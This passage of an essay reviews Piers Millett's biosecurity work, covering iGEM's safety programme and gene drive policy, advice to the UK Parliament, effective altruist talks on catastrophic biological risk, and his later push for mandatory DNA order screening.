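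The best-documented failure came in 2016, when a team from the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive. A gene drive makes a genetic change pass to more offspring than usual, so it could spread through a wild population and across borders. In *iGEM and Gene Drives* (2022), Millett, Alexanian and colleagues call the project a near miss. iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives in 2015 but thought it had years to write a policy. The team began only months after a key experiment in yeast, and iGEM did not realise what the team was doing until it arrived to present its results.

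The team had filled in its form, and the professional who reviewed it raised no concerns. The university's biosafety office did not know about the gene drive. The project involved no pathogen, toxin or invasive species, so the usual lists did not cover it. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues described the same weakness in the American rules. The team never got a complete drive to work, so no harm followed, and leading researchers did not consider the project dangerous.

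The committee drafted a policy at that year's finals and published it in February 2017. It bans gene drives unless a team persuades the committee to make an exception. The team must also discuss its plans with a scientist who has worked on gene drives and with a current or former regulator. Six teams reported gene drive projects in 2017 and 2018, but the committee found that none of them was building one. It clarified its definition, and no team had reported one since. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have worked by deterring teams, but the review process has never had to handle a real gene drive.

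Students have sometimes noticed risks that the formal checks were not designed to find. In 2018 a team from Bielefeld in Germany planned to engineer bacteria that would recycle electronic waste, then realised somebody could use them to destroy working electronics. It switched to recovering metals from mine water. Earlier Bielefeld teams had studied dual-use problems, which probably helped the 2018 team notice the risk. The team then ran an international survey, and 61% of the 249 respondents did not know what "dual use" meant.

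### Is a student competition a fair test?

*Governing emerging biotechnology* (Millett, 2018) called iGEM a "test-bed" for new ways to govern biology. iGEM suits that role because its teams work under many legal systems, often on technology that no regulator has yet considered, and it can change its rules every year. It can also show regulators where their rules are unclear. In 2018 a European team wanted to import a bacterial gene from Canada, and even Canadian government experts could not say whether exporting it required a licence. The team found a European supplier instead, and iGEM took the case to the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate such controls.

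Another team wanted to send engineered yeast into the stratosphere on a balloon from Brazil. According to Alexanian, the students contacted about 40 regulators around the world, and the ten or so who replied gave very different answers. As a compromise, iGEM had the students add an extract of melanin, a dark pigment, to the gel they grew their yeast on, and they did not fly the engineered yeast.

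But iGEM can exclude a team from a competition it badly wants to win, and few regulators can so easily put pressure on a company or private laboratory. Most projects are also fairly safe. In 2013, 90% of teams used host organisms from the lowest of the four standard risk groups, and iGEM forbids teams to release engineered organisms into the environment. Above all, the system relies on honest declarations. Alexanian said that only two or three members of most teams work on the safety form, and a malicious scientist would lie on it.

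Outside evidence is limited. *Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology in the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM)* (Guan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) found that more teams were reporting on safety and that their assessments had improved, though gaps remained. According to iGEM's history, 16% of teams had a safety section on their websites in 2008 and 100% did in 2011. Those gains came before Millett ran the programme, and they show better documentation more directly than better safety. Much of the later evidence comes from Millett and others who worked on the programme.

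iGEM is therefore a good place to discover that a rule is confusing or has a gap, but it can't show whether the rule would stop a determined attacker. Millett and colleagues are careful about this too. They warn that there are too few gene drive experts for national regulators to copy iGEM's consultations, and that a small group of advisers could get something wrong.

The programme has continued since Millett left. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026), whose Centre for Biosecurity has long had a place on the committee, reports that members still review safety forms, write guidance and discipline teams at the finals.

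### Advice to Parliament

Millett helped advise a British parliamentary inquiry into infectious diseases and bioweapons two years before *Future Proof*, the report on extreme risks that he co-wrote. Fifteen specialists met in Oxford for four hours in August 2019 and reduced 46 ideas to four recommendations. *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019) presents the results. Millett is a co-author, listed under FHI, iGEM and his consultancy, Biosecure.

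Britain's first Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, promised a central government contact for dual-use research, but Nelson and colleagues wrote that nobody had the job a year later. Scientists, funders and journal editors were also unsure who should check research for possible misuse. The submission cited *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and called for checks when scientists apply for money, while they do the work and before they publish.

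Nelson and colleagues wanted a Home Office minister to take ultimate responsibility for dual-use research, perhaps with an independent regulator to do the detailed work. This partly answered the question the information hazards paper had left open, though a minister might know little biology and would depend on advisers. Nelson and colleagues also proposed a Home Office liaison to build trust between biologists and the security services, as an FBI agent already did in the United States.

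The other two proposals were for new bodies. A Biosecurity Leadership Council, with one chair from government and one from outside, would bring experts together and map the country's risks. A National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety would write guidance for universities, companies and amateur laboratories, and encourage them to report accidents. Its model was a British centre that had changed how scientists use laboratory animals.

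All four recommendations concern who should be responsible, and none would by itself make an attack harder. The submission also discussed a more direct measure, screening DNA orders, but left it out of the final four. In 2006 *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA posted to a London address, and 13 years later Britain still had no rules or guidelines requiring or advising companies to screen orders. Nelson and colleagues noted that various bodies, including an industry group of DNA makers, recommended screening both the sequences and the customers. A new minister or council might have taken up screening, but Parliament could have asked for it straight away.

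## Talks, careers and influence among effective altruists

There seems to be no public recording or transcript of Millett speaking at EA Global, though his advice to Parliament is on record. Three other people gave the talks at the session he chaired in Geneva in December 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's programme. The best records of his views from those years are a magazine interview and the notes of two briefings for British politicians.

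### Consequence before likelihood

In *Defusing Biological Bombs*, an undated interview from Millett's time at FHI, the publisher of Vision magazine asked him why anyone should spend time on such rare threats. Millett replied that risk depends on both likelihood and consequences, and that he chose to study the events with the worst consequences. He thought a bioterror attack was very unlikely. He also distinguished attacks by scale, saying that a criminal might poison a spouse or a colleague, terrorists might harm tens or hundreds of people, and a state might aim for tens of thousands of casualties.

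Millett gave the gene drive as his example of an unforeseen danger, one that does not fit the usual picture of a germ that makes people ill. He also told Vision that catastrophes could combine, and that he would be "really surprised" if disease played no part in a worldwide breakdown of society. If he was right, better defences against disease would also help after a nuclear war or a famine, a benefit that the 2017 cost estimates leave out.

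He was less reliable on influenza. He said that a flu pandemic comes roughly every 50 years and that scientists thought the next one was long overdue. But flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, an average gap of about 30 years, and the last was fairly recent when he spoke.

APPG for Future Generations' *Bio-Technologies and Pandemics* (2018) summarises a talk Millett gave to a parliamentary group that promotes long-term thinking. He argued that biosecurity concerns every generation because children do not inherit their parents' immunity. Smallpox vaccination largely stopped half a century ago, so most people would have no protection if the disease returned. He also raised the legal problem that, in an emergency, doctors may want to use a vaccine that regulators have not yet licensed. American law protected the manufacturer in such cases, but British and EU law did not, and Millett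 suggested that Britain could change this after Brexit.

He spoke to politicians again on 21 January 2020, at a briefing where another speaker reported 291 cases of a new coronavirus. According to *Future biosecurity risks* (2020), the notes published by Parliament's science office, POST, Millett talked mostly about accidents. SARS had escaped from laboratories several times, and accidents in Britain had caused the world's last smallpox case in 1978 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. He argued that another escape becomes more likely as more places keep dangerous pathogens. He also thought that some terrorist groups were probably seeking biological weapons. This is compatible with his view that an attack is unlikely, since a group can seek such weapons and fail to get them to work, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

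Neither summary reports Millett mentioning human extinction. He seems to have made his case to politicians on grounds they already accepted, such as accidents, vaccines and gaps in the law.

### What Open Philanthropy told EA Global

Claire Zabel, who worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, focused instead on the long-term future. In her EA Global talk, *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel (2017) said that only a disaster that killed hundreds of millions or even billions of people was likely to threaten civilization in the long run. Her best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the greatest risk, followed by accidents and then natural outbreaks. She worried most about viruses, because they can spread fast and few drugs work against many kinds of them.

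Zabel thought biology was a smaller threat to the long-term future than AI. She also saw less to gain from work on it, since AI that went well could bring enormous benefits, while the best result in biosecurity is that nothing happens. She expected people who mean harm to account for more of the danger in biology than in AI, and thought millions of people might eventually be able to cause such harm. But defenders could develop countermeasures without those people's cooperation.

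Zabel said that few effective altruists worked in biosecurity at the time. She thought they could bring a concern for future generations, a willingness to rank priorities and some scepticism about established experts. Until very recently, she said, it had been "kind of taboo" in the field to discuss events that killed more than a million people. Funding was scarce, so researchers concentrated on smaller outbreaks that seemed more relevant to funders. She was enthusiastic about FHI's work but did not name Millett. Snyder-Beattie gave an introductory talk on the subject at EA Global the same year, *Biotechnology and existential risk* (2017).

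A year later, in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel told the conference that "our numbers are still few". Open Philanthropy had just chosen six people for awards to help them start biosecurity careers. She was unsure whether to repeat the awards, partly because people might take the money as an endorsement of career paths that nobody yet understood well.

She also described wanting to show a sensitive document to somebody she considered a promising ally. An adviser disagreed, so she withheld it, even though the caution felt excessive to her. She wanted to guard against the unilateralist's curse, which leaves a field only as safe as its least careful member. She admitted that secrecy made recruiting harder and left newcomers unsure what to work on.

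### Advice on careers

Millett gave no direct career advice in these remarks. He came closest when he told Vision that society should treat biologists and engineers as "part of the solution" instead of keeping them at a distance. They know best what their technology can do, and they are well placed to notice worrying behaviour in a colleague. He told politicians that Britain needed someone, perhaps just one official in the right department, to connect these scientists with the security services. Both remarks suggest that he valued people who could move between professions, as he had.

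Gregory Lewis of FHI gave much fuller advice in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a 2020 guide from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity. Lewis put discretion first, because a careless remark could help an attacker or offend officials whose support the field needed. He also recommended scientific training, ideally a doctorate, and noted that American citizenship helped because most of the work was in the United States. Like Zabel, he advised students to learn the science before the policy, because moving from policy to science is harder. He recommended iGEM, whose safety programme Millett ran, as useful experience.

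Lewis argued that an effective altruist who becomes a vaccine scientist mostly takes the place of another competent one. An effective altruist who helps decide a science budget could move money towards the worst risks, which few other candidates would do. This argument assumes that the effective altruist has better priorities than the person who would otherwise have had the job, and sceptics doubt that assumption.

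Very few jobs dealt directly with catastrophic biological risk, so Lewis suggested that most people start in government, science or an international organisation and apply their experience to it later. Millett had followed this path, spending a decade at the UN before joining FHI, though nothing suggests that he planned it that way. Lewis also warned that established experts do not always get on with a new group of outsiders. He thought relations had been better in biosecurity than in most fields, and Millett's contacts probably helped.

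### Where the 2017 paper's figures went

Lewis made the clearest use of "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" in his guide. He reproduced the 2008 survey, put the paper's three historical models in a table and cited its cost range of $0.13 to $1,600 per year of healthy life. But he called the models an extremely large leap of extrapolation and did not base his own estimate on them. He put the chance of a man-made biological catastrophe this century at about 1% or more, mainly because biotechnology was advancing in worrying ways and had no long record of safety. He used "catastrophe" to mean roughly the death of a tenth of humanity, so his estimate is not directly comparable with the paper's figures for extinction.

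Lewis could have made the same recommendation without the paper. 80,000 Hours had published a profile on biosecurity in 2016, a year before the paper appeared. Lewis was also a colleague of both its authors, so his use of it is weak evidence of its reach outside FHI. He thanked 15 people for their help, including Snyder-Beattie and Zabel, but not Millett.

The numbers lost their original meaning as they spread. Effective Altruism New Zealand, which refers readers to the 80,000 Hours guide, gives the same range for the cost of work "to prevent and prepare for the next pandemic", beside an estimate of $128 to $158 for the best global health charities. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range is for preventing extinction, and it counts all future generations. On the paper's inputs, preventing ordinary pandemics costs considerably more for each year of life saved. The New Zealand page calls its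 figures highly speculative, but a donor could still conclude, without support from the paper, that pandemic preparedness is probably a better buy than malaria nets.

### Other sources of influence

Open Philanthropy did far more than Millett to build the field. Jaime Yassif recommended about $40 million of its biosecurity grants before moving to NTI, according to 80,000 Hours. By 2025 Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, under Snyder-Beattie, had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the size of the grant that brought Millett to FHI.

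Watson (2018), of the Johns Hopkins centre, explained its definition of a global catastrophic biological risk at EA Global in *Assessing global catastrophic biological risks*, and suggested how the audience could get involved. The centre's journal, *Health Security*, devoted a special issue to these risks and published both of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 papers.

Covid-19 then gave governments a reason unrelated to FHI to care about pandemics, so it is hard to credit any one person with the policies that followed.

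Millett's influence is easier to see in the people around him. Tessa Alexanian, his colleague at iGEM, now works on DNA screening at IBBIS, according to her EA Forum profile (Tessa A.). Before joining FHI, Janvi Ahuja interned at the UN unit where Millett had worked, according to Hear This Idea, though there is no sign that he arranged this. At EA Global in Washington, Yassif, Cameron and Pannu (2022) discussed NTI's plan for IBBIS, but Millett was not listed as a speaker in that session.

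### Objections to the focus on extinction

Some biosecurity specialists disliked the new priorities. Zabel said they worried that a focus on speculative disasters would take attention and money away from people who are suffering now, and she called this intuition very reasonable.

Lewis replied in the 80,000 Hours guide that much of the work serves both purposes. A system that spots unusual diseases can detect a small outbreak or the start of a catastrophe, and an event that threatens civilization would also kill vast numbers of people alive today. This answer works well for disease surveillance but less well for drugs that would be useful only in the worst case. Zabel recommended looking for such projects because other funders neglect them.

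The biosecurity scholar Saskia Popescu disagreed with Lewis about which threats are existential. Lewis had excluded antibiotic resistance because even the 100 million deaths over 35 years in a pessimistic forecast would not end civilization, and because humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its history. Popescu called resistance an "existential threat" and argued that it could make a flu pandemic much deadlier, since many flu patients die of subsequent bacterial infections. Lewis thought she was partly using "existential" in a different sense. But her argument is also about how dangers combine, which Millett had urged Vision's readers to consider, and the forecast Lewis used covers resistance in isolation.

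Lewis himself also noted that a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 78 million people, far more than lived in prehistoric times, and that they would keep much of today's knowledge. If they could rebuild, most biological catastrophes would not destroy humanity's future. People who care mainly about that future would then have reason to rank biological risk further below AI risk, because they think extinction is a larger share of the danger from AI.

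### Dependence on a few donors

Lewis wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy made the great majority of grants aimed explicitly at catastrophic biological risks. A field with one main funder can easily overlook what that funder overlooks, and young researchers may copy the funder's opinions to get hired. Zabel had a form of the same concern, fearing that awards would look like endorsements.

The movement's money also paid for some of the forums where its ideas reached politicians. Cambridge students created the parliamentary group that Millett addressed in 2018, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2018). EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* records that by June 2022 the group had received over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These ties don't make Millett's advice wrong, but they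 do mean that agreement about a risk among FHI, its funder and its hosts was not independent confirmation.

Defenders can point out that the alternative was often no money at all. Zabel said in 2017 that a long shortage of funds had driven many people out of biosecurity and made it very hard for young people to enter. Other donors have since appeared. Effective Giving, an advisory group based in Amsterdam, allocated more than $30 million in 2021, mostly to biosecurity, according to Hear This Idea (2022). However, it seems to share much of Open Philanthropy's outlook, so it adds money without adding much diversity of views. The dependence is also limited to one part of the field, since the US government alone planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

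### Screening DNA orders

By April 2024 Millett was the head of IBBIS, and the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee asked him how Britain should govern engineered biology. He does not mention extinction in the transcript of that session, *Engineering biology* (2024). His first recommendation was to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a measure that he and his co-authors had left out of their four main proposals to Parliament in 2019.

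Millett argued that computers, including AI, were making it quicker and cheaper to design organisms, for both good and harmful purposes. Governments would find it very hard to control information, but a harmful design must be made into physical DNA before it can hurt anybody, and the company making the DNA can check the order and the customer. He said an attacker would not need elaborate facilities, since no laboratory in Britain's biological weapons programme of the 1940s came close to modern high-containment standards.

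Only a few British companies make DNA, so a screening rule for them alone would achieve little if researchers could order from abroad. Millett therefore wanted scientists to buy only from companies that screen orders, and suggested making this a condition of public research funding, as the United States had done. Britain could also demand proof of screening from any foreign firm that wanted to sell it engineered products. IBBIS was about to release a free screening tool, which would remove two common excuses for not screening, the cost and the reluctance to show customers' orders to an outside company.

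Sophie Rose, a policy adviser who gave evidence beside him, pointed out that companies had no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer, so two careful firms could reach different decisions about the same order. Millett's answer was a more detailed international standard, which large companies would find hard to ignore. Alexanian (2024) said in *Preventing Engineered Pandemics*, a talk at EA Global the same year, that specialists had been calling for screening for almost two decades and that fear of AI might finally persuade governments to require it.

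Millett had spent much of his career working on the Biological Weapons Convention, but he told the peers that substantive progress there on engineered biology would be very hard in the short to medium term because some states did not want multilateral talks to succeed on any subject. He preferred technical standards and the Australia Group's export controls, and he wanted to extend those controls from whole organisms to genetic parts and databases of dangerous sequences.

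Millett had proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council in the 2019 submission, and in 2020 he again asked for a body to link researchers with government. By 2024 the council existed, and he and Rose were both members. Of Millett's proposals, this one most closely matches something a government did, although Covid-19 and many other advisers could also explain it. When a committee member asked what the council had done to make Britain safer, Millett did not name any harm it had prevented. He said that it had advised on screening and gave researchers an informal way to report worries, where previously they had only a police tip line that few would use for a vague suspicion.

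### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie's current plan is designed for the possibility that prevention will fail. Its four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that stop germs from spreading through the air, early detection, and medical countermeasures. He told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons get through however much the defender spends, but that cheap defences against biological threats could protect people until vaccines and drugs were ready. One such defence is a disinfectant that people can make at home with salt water and electricity.

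He suggested that one philanthropist could protect all of Norway for about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person, which is about the price of one reusable mask. His conclusion, "no more pandemics in Norway", is too optimistic, because people have to eat, sleep and look after sick relatives, and some will refuse to wear a mask. Still, a donor could pay for the plan without waiting for any government, while Millett's screening rules need the cooperation of companies and states around the world.

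Recruiters for the field have adopted the same four measures. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recent appeal to effective altruists, cites an estimate that these measures could remove almost 95% of the risk, and says the main constraint is a shortage of people. The measures may well do better than the general health improvements in the 2017 calculation, but nobody has measured the risk well enough to justify a figure like 95%.

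Masks would also help in a natural pandemic, which DNA screening can't prevent, though screening might stop an attack before anyone needed a mask. Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree most closely on detection. Millett told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Britain should have kept investing in genetic sequencing to track which pathogens circulate from day to day, because without that record nobody could recognise an unusual one. Ahuja worked with MIT's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which studies early warning of pandemics, on how to tell from wastewater how far a disease has spread. She told Hear This Idea that this was very difficult because many things alter the signal on its way through the sewers.
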